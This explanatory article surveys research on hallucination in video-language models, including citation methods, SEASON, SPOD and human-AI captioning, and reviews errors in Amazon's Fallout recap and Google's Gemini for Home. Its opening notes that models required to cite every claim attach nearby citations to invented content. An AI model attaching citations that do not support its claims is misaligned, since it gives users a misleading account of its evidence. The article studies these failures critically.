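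The editing instructions probably contribute to the problem. They require a citation for every factual claim and forbid changes to the text, but provide no way to mark a claim as unsupported. A model that finds no evidence for an invented laugh can't delete it, so the easiest way to comply is to cite something nearby. Timeline prompts that required a time for every event similarly pressured models to supply one even without evidence.

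### Finding the evidence first

Program-aided generation reverses the order. The model starts by writing a plan made up of three operations:

1. **Find:** search the video for an event and return its times.
2. **Describe:** look at one segment and write down what it shows.
3. **Synthesise:** combine the descriptions into an answer, without access to the video.

For the kitchen clip, a plan might search for "a cup falling", describe the segment the search returns, and answer from that description. The software automatically cites the segment each description is based on. After every step, it also checks that the output follows from the evidence the step received.

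Wan and colleagues tested four versions, which differ in two ways. A logic plan resembles computer code, with loops, conditions and counts, while a narrative plan consists of instructions to describe and combine scenes in ordinary language. In the "declarative" versions, the model writes the times into the plan itself. In the "imperative" versions, it writes a search query and a tool finds the times. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash on WorldSense, in percent:

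| Method | Precision | Recall | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations with the answer | 64.0 | 69.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Citations after the answer | 68.8 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| Logic, times in the plan | 75.2 | 78.5 | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| Logic, search | 77.7 | 79.9 | 76.4 | 60.0 |
| Narrative, times in the plan | 71.8 | 73.5 | 70.9 | 55.7 |
| Narrative, search | 71.2 | 80.7 | 74.2 | 58.6 |

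Searching scored 2.1 points higher than naming times in the logic versions and 3.3 points higher in the narrative versions. A model that names a time has to work out when something happened from a single viewing of the whole video. A model that searches only has to specify what to look for, and the tool compares the query with the footage. This result fits the earlier finding that models recognise an event more reliably than they write down its time. The advantage is small, and in the narrative versions it came mainly from higher recall, with a little from coverage, while precision fell slightly.

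Searching can also cause overcounting. When asked how many times a high note appears, the logic plan with search collected too many candidates and gave a count above the correct answer of two. The logic plan with named times answered correctly, while both narrative plans gave vague or invented counts.

All four versions were less accurate than plain citation, by 7.4 points on average. With about 100 questions, a six-point drop in one version could be chance, but drops in all four make a real loss of accuracy more likely. Wan and colleagues also report a fall from 90.0% to 84.7% on Video-MMMU. The 90.0% baseline does not match their main results, where Gemini 3 Flash scores 86.8% without citations, so the true loss may be closer to two points.

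The loss may occur because the final step can't look at the video and so can't recover any detail the descriptions left out. A model answering in the ordinary way can draw on the whole clip, including evidence it would struggle to cite. Wan and colleagues add that the programs sometimes found the right evidence but combined it badly.

The higher grounding scores should also be treated with some caution, because a description of one short segment is easy to support when it cites that segment. The check after each step is also nearly the same as the MuRGAt judge's, so the programs were partly filtering their text by the criterion later used to score it.

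### SEASON: comparing the video with altered copies

Contrastive decoding changes how the model chooses words, which citations and search programs do not. It runs the model on the real input and on a damaged copy, then favours words that are more likely with the real input. If a word is just as likely with the damaged copy, it probably came from patterns learned in training rather than from the picture.

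SEASON, which Wu and colleagues released in December 2025, uses two damaged copies of the video. One has random noise added, which obscures objects. To make the other, the method mixes each frame's features with the average over all frames at every layer of the vision encoder, which leaves people and objects recognisable but makes it hard to tell when anything happened.

Before it turns scores into probabilities, a language model gives each candidate word y a raw score s(y). SEASON combines the scores from the real video V, the noisy copy V_S and the time-blurred copy V_T:

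$$s_{\text{new}}(y)=(1+\alpha)\,s(y\mid V)-\alpha\,\big[w_S\,s(y\mid V_S)+w_T\,s(y\mid V_T)\big]$$

α sets the strength of the correction, and the weights w_S and w_T add up to 1. The method recalculates the weights for each word from attention, which measures how strongly the previous word drew on each frame. If blurring time shifts the attention more than noise does, w_T is larger than w_S.

Suppose the text so far is "The cup", and the only candidates are "stands", with a score of 2.2, and "falls", with 2.0. "Falls" then has a probability of 45%. With the time-blurred copy, "stands" still scores 2.2 but "falls" drops to 1.0. If α and w_T are both 1, the new scores are 2.2 for "stands" and 3.0 for "falls", which raises the probability of "falls" to 69%.

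Wu and colleagues tested SEASON with eight frames per video on VidHalluc, a benchmark for hallucination in video. The table shows scores without and with the method.

| Model | Order of scenes | Scene changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7B | 53.0 → 77.5 | 63.7 → 60.3 | 70.3 → 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 59.0 → 77.7 | 74.9 → 71.9 | 73.4 → 78.7 |
| LLaVA-Video, 7B | 38.0 → 50.3 | 51.2 → 49.9 | 63.8 → 66.5 |
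| LLaVA-OneVision, 72B | 67.3 → 76.0 | 42.7 → 40.4 | 69.4 → 71.5 |

SEASON improved scene-order scores by a large margin and barely changed scores on general video tests. But scores fell slightly for every model on the scene-change task, the only one of VidHalluc's four tasks that includes a score for written descriptions. Wu and colleagues also chose the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should. On the two 7B models they timed, SEASON took 41 to 55% longer per answer.

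The noisy copy alone produced most of the improvement in scene order, raising LLaVA-OneVision from 53.0 to 75.7 and Qwen2.5-VL from 59.0 to 77.0. The time-blurred copy, which SEASON includes to expose errors about time, raised them to 77.7 and 79.3 when used alone, only about two points higher than ordinary noise.

The sample captions also show that a method that corrects the order of events can still leave a model free to embellish them. In one clip, somebody adds food to a bowl while a dog gives a woman a high five. LLaVA-OneVision described these events as happening one after the other. With SEASON, it correctly described them as simultaneous, but also wrote of "a heartwarming scene of companionship and mutual understanding", although the prompt had asked for a brief caption. In another sample, the caption grew from one sentence to a paragraph that ended with a "peaceful and contemplative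 atmosphere".

### SPOD: turning up the signal for change

SPOD works on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Lin, Liu and Fang (2026), in *SPOD*, argue that these numbers already record when scenes change, but that ordinary decoding underuses the information. Their method needs no damaged copies and only one run of the model:

1. In the middle layers, it compares each frame's hidden state with those of all the other frames. A frame that closely resembles some frames and differs sharply from others gets more weight, because it probably lies near a change of scene. Frames relevant to the question also get more weight.
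2. In a deeper layer, it subtracts each frame's state from the next one's and finds the four main directions in which the states change. These form the temporal part.
3. It finds four more directions in the hidden states of the text, after removing anything that overlaps with the temporal part. Lin and colleagues call this the prior part, and say it mostly holds static content such as what objects are present and where.
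4. At the final layer, it multiplies the temporal part by 1.2 and the prior part by 0.5, and leaves the rest alone.

With 16 frames per video, SPOD raised the overall VidHalluc score by an average of 10.07 points across three 7B models. Qwen2.5-VL's overall score rose from 64.2 to 73.5, and its scene-order score rose from 59.2 to 68.2. The 72B version, which already scored 84.0 on scene order, gained only 1.7 points there. Speed fell from 12.90 to 12.07 tokens per second, a much smaller drop than SEASON's. BLEU, which measures word overlap, fell from 10.64 to 10.35.

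These gains are not comparable with SEASON's. On the same benchmark, Wu and colleagues measured 73.4 for the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, almost the same score that Lin and colleagues got after applying SPOD. Lin and colleagues' baseline was lower, and they used twice as many frames. Differences in set-up can therefore affect scores as much as the remedy does.

### Was the evidence there all along?

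Both methods improve the answers without retraining the model or showing it more footage. The model may already have had the right evidence but answered from prior expectations instead. However, an adjustment can also raise a score by changing how likely the model is to give a particular answer, without drawing on any evidence.

That appears to be what happens in still images. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined three contrastive methods, one of which compares a picture with a noisy copy. When LLaVA-1.5 wrongly said that an object was present, the noisy-copy method pushed the answer further towards "yes" 96.5% of the time. Adding the same constant to the score for every question, whatever the image, gave 86.9% correct answers, more than any of the three methods. In captions, random adjustments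 of a similar size and greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word each time, both did as well as the contrastive methods or better. An earlier critique, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), called such gains on a yes-or-no benchmark highly misleading.

Bendre and colleagues did not test SEASON, and their findings may not apply to video questions about order. Some of SEASON's results suggest that it matters how the comparison copy of the video is altered. For LLaVA-OneVision, comparing the video with a copy whose frames were shuffled did not improve performance on scene order, while using a noisy copy or a blurred one improved it greatly. Ruling out a simple change in answering habits would still require a control with a constant or random adjustment.

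The still-image study supports half of the argument. From the eighth layer onwards, a simple classifier could detect from LLaVA-1.5's hidden states whether an object was present, but contrastive decoding made almost no use of this information.

SPOD has more direct support because Lin and colleagues looked for the evidence before trying to amplify it. Their distinctiveness score was on average 2.8 times as high for frames that annotators had linked to scene changes as for static ones. But frames of a kitchen and a beach look different, so they should produce different hidden states even in a model that does not represent their order. Lin and colleagues also found that five directions held about 90% of the variation between frames, which is less striking because 16 frames allow at most 15 directions.

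Lin and colleagues also tested the two adjustments separately. For Qwen2.5-VL on scene order, amplifying the temporal part raised the score by 2.5 points and weakening the prior part raised it by 0.6, but doing both raised it by 9.1. This is consistent with a conflict between evidence and expectation. The case would be stronger if rescaling randomly chosen directions by the same amounts did not help, but the published ablation table doesn't include that test.

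Even if static associations overrule evidence about time, that is different from a narrative prior, which is a bias toward coherent stories. The prior part of SPOD comes from the words in the prompt and is supposed to represent objects and layout, not a storyline. A model that gives too much weight to "kitchen" and too little to "falling" will misdescribe a cup falling in a kitchen, whether or not it also has a narrative prior.

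### Sharing the work with people

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the captions and people check them. The team spent a year working with more than 100 filmmakers, game designers and other professionals to define what a caption should cover, including the difference between moving a camera and zooming. The rules allow only what a viewer can observe, which would exclude SEASON's "heartwarming scene".

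People first label details that captions often miss, such as camera shake. A model drafts a caption from the video and these labels. A trained annotator then writes a critique explaining what is wrong and how to fix it, and the model revises the caption. The annotator keeps adjusting the critique until the caption is right, and a second person reviews the result. One round of critique and revision was enough for 95% of captions.

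On a five-point scale, the drafts averaged 3.9 and the final captions 5.0. The project's own annotators gave these ratings, so the perfect average mostly shows that the people responsible for the final captions were satisfied with them. The drafts did worst on spatial details, at 3.3, partly because models confuse a person's left with the left of the frame. Correcting the spatial details took five minutes per video, a third of the total time.

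Trained annotators took 15 minutes in total to annotate a clip of about six seconds. Untrained workers writing from scratch took just as long, but produced 110 words instead of 405 and made more serious mistakes. At the trained annotators' rate, an hour of footage would take 150 hours of work and yield about 240,000 words. New annotators also needed one and a half to three months of paid training, which is the main reason the collection stopped at about 4,000 videos.

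Some of that labour can be reused as training data. Cen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the drafts, critiques and final captions, then tested whether it could tell a corrected caption from its draft. It was right 89.8% of the time, up from 38.4% before training, which is worse than guessing and means it had tended to prefer the version with the mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.0%. When the researchers inserted errors into the critiques before training, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell to 47.1%.

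The trained model's captions also matched the human-approved wording better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did, with a BLEU-4 of 18.2 against 5.1. This is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the model had learned the project's style and BLEU-4 rewards shared phrases.

### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | Accuracy of answers | Computation | Human labour | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations after the answer | Same as without citations | A second pass over the video | None | Citations can interrupt sentences |
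| Search programs | 5 to 10 points lower on WorldSense | Several model calls per answer | None | Wordy in the narrative version with search |
| SEASON | Higher on scene order, lower on scene changes | 41–55% more time | None | Longer, more ornate sample captions |
| SPOD | Higher on most tests | About 6% slower | None | Slightly lower word overlap |
| Human oversight | Not tested on questions | Drafting and revision | 15 minutes per six-second clip, plus training | About 400 words per clip |

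SPOD seems to need the fewest resources, but neither it nor SEASON provides the citations a reader needs to verify a description. A second pass could add them to text from either method. For a recording that mostly requires observation, such as the gardening video, this pass has little downside and makes more of the text checkable. For a lecture, it may do more harm than good unless the model can leave deductions uncited.

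Only human oversight reliably removes false claims, and it is too expensive for most footage. It would be cheaper to have the second pass mark claims for which it finds no evidence, so that people check only those. This would depend on the model detecting its own unsupported claims, and Qwen3-VL's preference for uncorrected drafts suggests that the model would need training first.

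## Errors in released products: television recaps and home cameras

In autumn 2025, Amazon and Google each released automatic video descriptions to customers, and users found mistakes within weeks. The public reports are individual examples, so they show what kinds of error reached customers but not how often either product fails. Some of these errors would pass the metrics that researchers use.

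### A recap that moved 2077 to the 1950s

On 19 November 2025, Amazon launched a test version of Video Recaps, which summarise earlier seasons for returning viewers (PPC Land, 2025). The test covered five series, including *Fallout*, which follows the survivors of a nuclear war and streams on Amazon's Prime Video.

According to Amazon, the Video Recaps software analyses a season's main plot points and character arcs, then selects clips and combines them with dialogue, music and an AI-generated voiceover. The description includes no human check and does not specify whether the software works from frames, subtitles, scripts or a mixture. Amazon built Video Recaps on X-Ray Recaps, an older feature that writes text summaries. Amazon says X-Ray Recaps analyses video segments together with subtitles or dialogue to describe events, places and times. Video Recaps may use the same inputs.

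The *Fallout* recap contained two errors. The narrator placed the flashbacks in the 1950s, but they take place in 2077. Amazon's earlier publicity for the series implies this date, because it sets the main story in 2296, 219 years after the nuclear war.

The other error concerned the last episode, in which the Ghoul, a mutated survivor of the war, invites the heroine Lucy to join him in pursuing her father. According to TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI ‘Fallout’ Recap Back in the Vault*, the recap presented the invitation as a choice between dying and leaving with him, implying that he would kill her if she refused.

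A viewer posted both errors on X on 24 November, five days after the launch. The entertainment site GamesRadar+ reproduced the post on 11 December and confirmed the errors independently. Amazon removed the recap the next day, five days before the second season began. The Independent's *Amazon removes AI recap from Fallout after mistakes* reported the removal. Engadget's *Amazon pulls its bad AI video recaps after Fallout fallout* found that the web version of Prime Video no longer offered video recaps for any of the five series. Engadget and Gizmodo (2025) asked Amazon for comment, but neither article includes a reply.

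A human check of the recap would have taken little work. The Independent quoted someone who had cut or supervised dozens of recaps, saying that a show's assistant editors normally make them during regular hours. An editor who knows the series could check a short recap far faster than Cen and colleagues' annotators could write detailed captions for unfamiliar clips.

### A picture that seems to support the wrong date

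The flashbacks do look like the 1950s. Todd Howard, an executive producer of the series, said in Amazon's publicity that *Fallout* draws on the future as people imagined it in the 1950s and 1960s. TheWrap's *‘Fallout’ Timeline Explained* adds that nobody in this alternate history invented the microprocessor. Televisions therefore look old, and the cars have 1950s styling but run on electricity.

Suppose the recap had included citations, and its sentence about the 1950s cited a frame of a living room with an old-fashioned television. MuRGAt's judge model would receive the claim and that frame. The frame does not strictly entail the date, since a costume drama filmed last year could look the same. But if the judge has learned the same association between furniture and decade, it might well accept the claim, which would raise attribution F1, MuRGAt's measure of citation quality. The recap's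 viewers faced a similar problem, because any flashback clip on screen would have seemed to confirm the narration.

The evidence against the date lies elsewhere in the season, or outside it, so the judge would never see it. Measures of timing would not catch the error either. A system could locate every flashback with a perfect IoU and still misdate the scenes by more than a century. The chronology questions in QEVA, the quiz-based metric, test only the order of events. Flashbacks from the 1950s and flashbacks from 2077 both come before a main story in 2296, so the recap could score perfectly on these questions while implying a gap of about 340 years instead of 219.

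QEVA's factuality score might catch the error through a question about when the flashbacks take place. But if the Gemini model that answers from the video also got the date wrong because of the decor, the recap's date would count as correct. A written reference is safer, such as the human caption in ARGUS, which would penalise the date if the caption gave the year. Amazon's publicity would also have worked as a reference.

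### The choice that Lucy did not face

The Ghoul's ultimatum is an invented event in a real scene. A citation to that scene would give a judge the relevant dialogue, so a citation check is more likely to catch this error than the error in the date.

A checker that splits the recap's sentence into atomic facts could still miss the error. Published accounts of the wording differ slightly, but in all of them Lucy can die or leave with the Ghoul. The checker might extract three facts: the Ghoul offers Lucy a choice, one option is death, and the other is to go with him. None of these identifies who would kill her. Soldiers are attacking the building during the episode, so a lenient judge could read "death" as a warning about them and accept all three. The original sentence is misleading because it implies that the Ghoul is threatening Lucy, and that implication is lost when the facts are separated.

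Even if a metric detected both errors, the average score could still be high. A recap with 40 claims and these two mistakes would have a precision of 95%. A viewer would probably consider it much worse than that score suggests, since one mistake misplaces every flashback and the other changes the relationship between two main characters just before a new season.

TheWrap attributes the wrong date to the retro-futuristic design. This is the outlet's inference, not an explanation from Amazon, but it is convincing because it requires only a learned link between a visual style and a decade. The narrative prior does not help explain the error, because the 1950s date does not make the plot more coherent.

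The ultimatum is a better candidate. Gizmodo described it as a hallucinated emotional climax, and a story-driven model might well produce one. But a misread line of dialogue or a clumsy attempt to condense the scene could produce the same sentence. Amazon also designed the feature to find a season's most pivotal moments, which could encourage dramatic wording regardless of the model's own tendencies. No published evidence distinguishes between these causes.

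### What Gemini for Home receives and writes

Google's home-camera service describes recordings that usually have no plot, though its launch announcement, *Gemini for Home*, promised camera alerts that "tell the whole story". Google began releasing the service in early access in October 2025. It writes a description of each recorded event, a shorter version for phone alerts, and an evening summary of the day called Home Brief.

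According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, the descriptions can also cover nine kinds of sound, including barking, footsteps and breaking glass. They do not cover speech, and the system captures sound only after motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle triggers a recording. Google's *Gemini for Home* post for developers adds that software on the camera selects keyframes, still pictures from the event, and sends them and other data to Google's servers for use with the event video.

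Some of the resulting errors appear in Ars Technica's review *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room*, which takes its title from one of the descriptions. Others appear in user complaints that Android Authority, a technology site, collected on 13 October.

| What the product described | What was there | Source | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deer in the family room | A dog | Ars Technica | Mistaken object |
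| A person in the family room | Nobody | Ars Technica | Invented event or mistaken object |
| Raccoons | Cats | Android Authority | Mistaken object |
| A person on the porch | A dog on a walk across the street | Android Authority | Wrong place, perhaps also a mistaken object |
| A person moving in a room | A car passing at night with its lights on | Android Authority | Mistaken object and wrong place |
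| Activity in the house | Nobody at home for 24 hours | Android Authority | Invented event or mistaken object |

Somebody was presumably walking the dog across the street, so the system may have detected a real person and put them in the wrong place. If so, its only other error was leaving out the dog.

Later that month, Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025) reported that the product had also made up names for people. One summary described "Michael" taking out the trash, and another called a man who lived alone "Sarah". Tom's Guide's *Google Home acting "pretty creepy" as users report fake identities* noted several such reports within a week.

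The users found these errors because they could open the recording or already knew who lived in the house. A person who relies on the summary instead of watching the recordings has no such check. The published examples are also a skewed sample, since few people post about correct descriptions.

### Checking a deer, a ghost and a name

As with the flashbacks, the deer alert could have been perfectly timed, so only a check of the content can catch the error. Given the clip, MuRGAt's judge should reject "a deer enters the room", unless poor light or an awkward angle causes the same mistake. A description by someone who knows the household would be more reliable, but nobody writes one for an ordinary day of home recordings.

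Video of a man carrying a bag does not show that his name is Michael, so a strict judge would reject the name even if it were correct. The evidence for the name is in the household's library of familiar faces, not in the video, so a useful test would have to give the judge the library as well.

In response to the report about names, Google said that the features were in early access and that it was investing in more accurate facial identification. A faulty face match could explain a wrong name if the household had saved that name for someone else. If the household had not saved a Michael or Sarah, the language model probably generated the name. It is unclear from the reports which happened.

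Software with a high average score can still send many false alerts about intruders. Suppose an indoor camera records ten events a day in an empty house, mostly pets and headlights, and the software is right that no person is there in 99% of them but reports one in the other 1%. The household would get about 36 false alarms a year. If a burglar came once in 20 years, there would be about 730 false alarms for each real intruder.

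### Misrecognition or a good story?

Misrecognition explains most of these errors. A dog is much more likely than a deer in a family room, so a model that relied on what was likely should have written "dog". The model even described the deer's visit as unexpected. Poor recognition of shapes in small or dark pictures is also enough to explain why headlights were described as a person and cats as raccoons.

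"Michael was seen taking out the trash" fits the narrative prior better, since it describes an ordinary household event with a character whose name was already available. But it could just as easily combine a correct observation with a wrong face match. Comparing each evening's Home Brief with the descriptions of the separate events would help show where an error arose. An error that appears only in the summary might come from joining events into a story of the day, but one already present in the description of a single event cannot.

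Ars Technica's reviewer told the product that the animals were dogs. The product then reported deer less often, but sometimes described a deer that was "probably" just a dog. The added information seems to have changed the wording more than the recognition. If such a correction works too well, a household with dogs may get no warning of a real wild animal.

### Fewer descriptions

Google lets users rate each description with a thumbs up or down, and it later changed the product in response to feedback. Android Authority reported that Gemini for Home stopped describing events in which the camera detected only generic motion, and that Google shortened the average Home Brief. Google said these changes would make the timeline clearer and the summary quicker to read, and did not present them as a correction of false descriptions.

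They could still reduce the number of errors. If the camera classifies passing headlights as motion, the language model no longer describes the clip and so can't report a person in it. But if the camera's own detector mistakes the headlights for a person, the model will still generate a description. The change also creates omissions, since a shelf that collapses in an empty room may now go undescribed.

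Complaints continued after the launch. A user in Australia objected that the product mislabelled animals and called open-backed utility vehicles "trucks" instead of "utes", the local word. Android Authority accepted the complaint about animals but was less troubled by the vehicles, since an American would call many utes pickup trucks. The same disagreement could affect a metric that compares descriptions with a written reference. If an Australian annotator had written "ute", a strict judge might count "truck" as a hallucination, although both words describe the vehicle in the picture.
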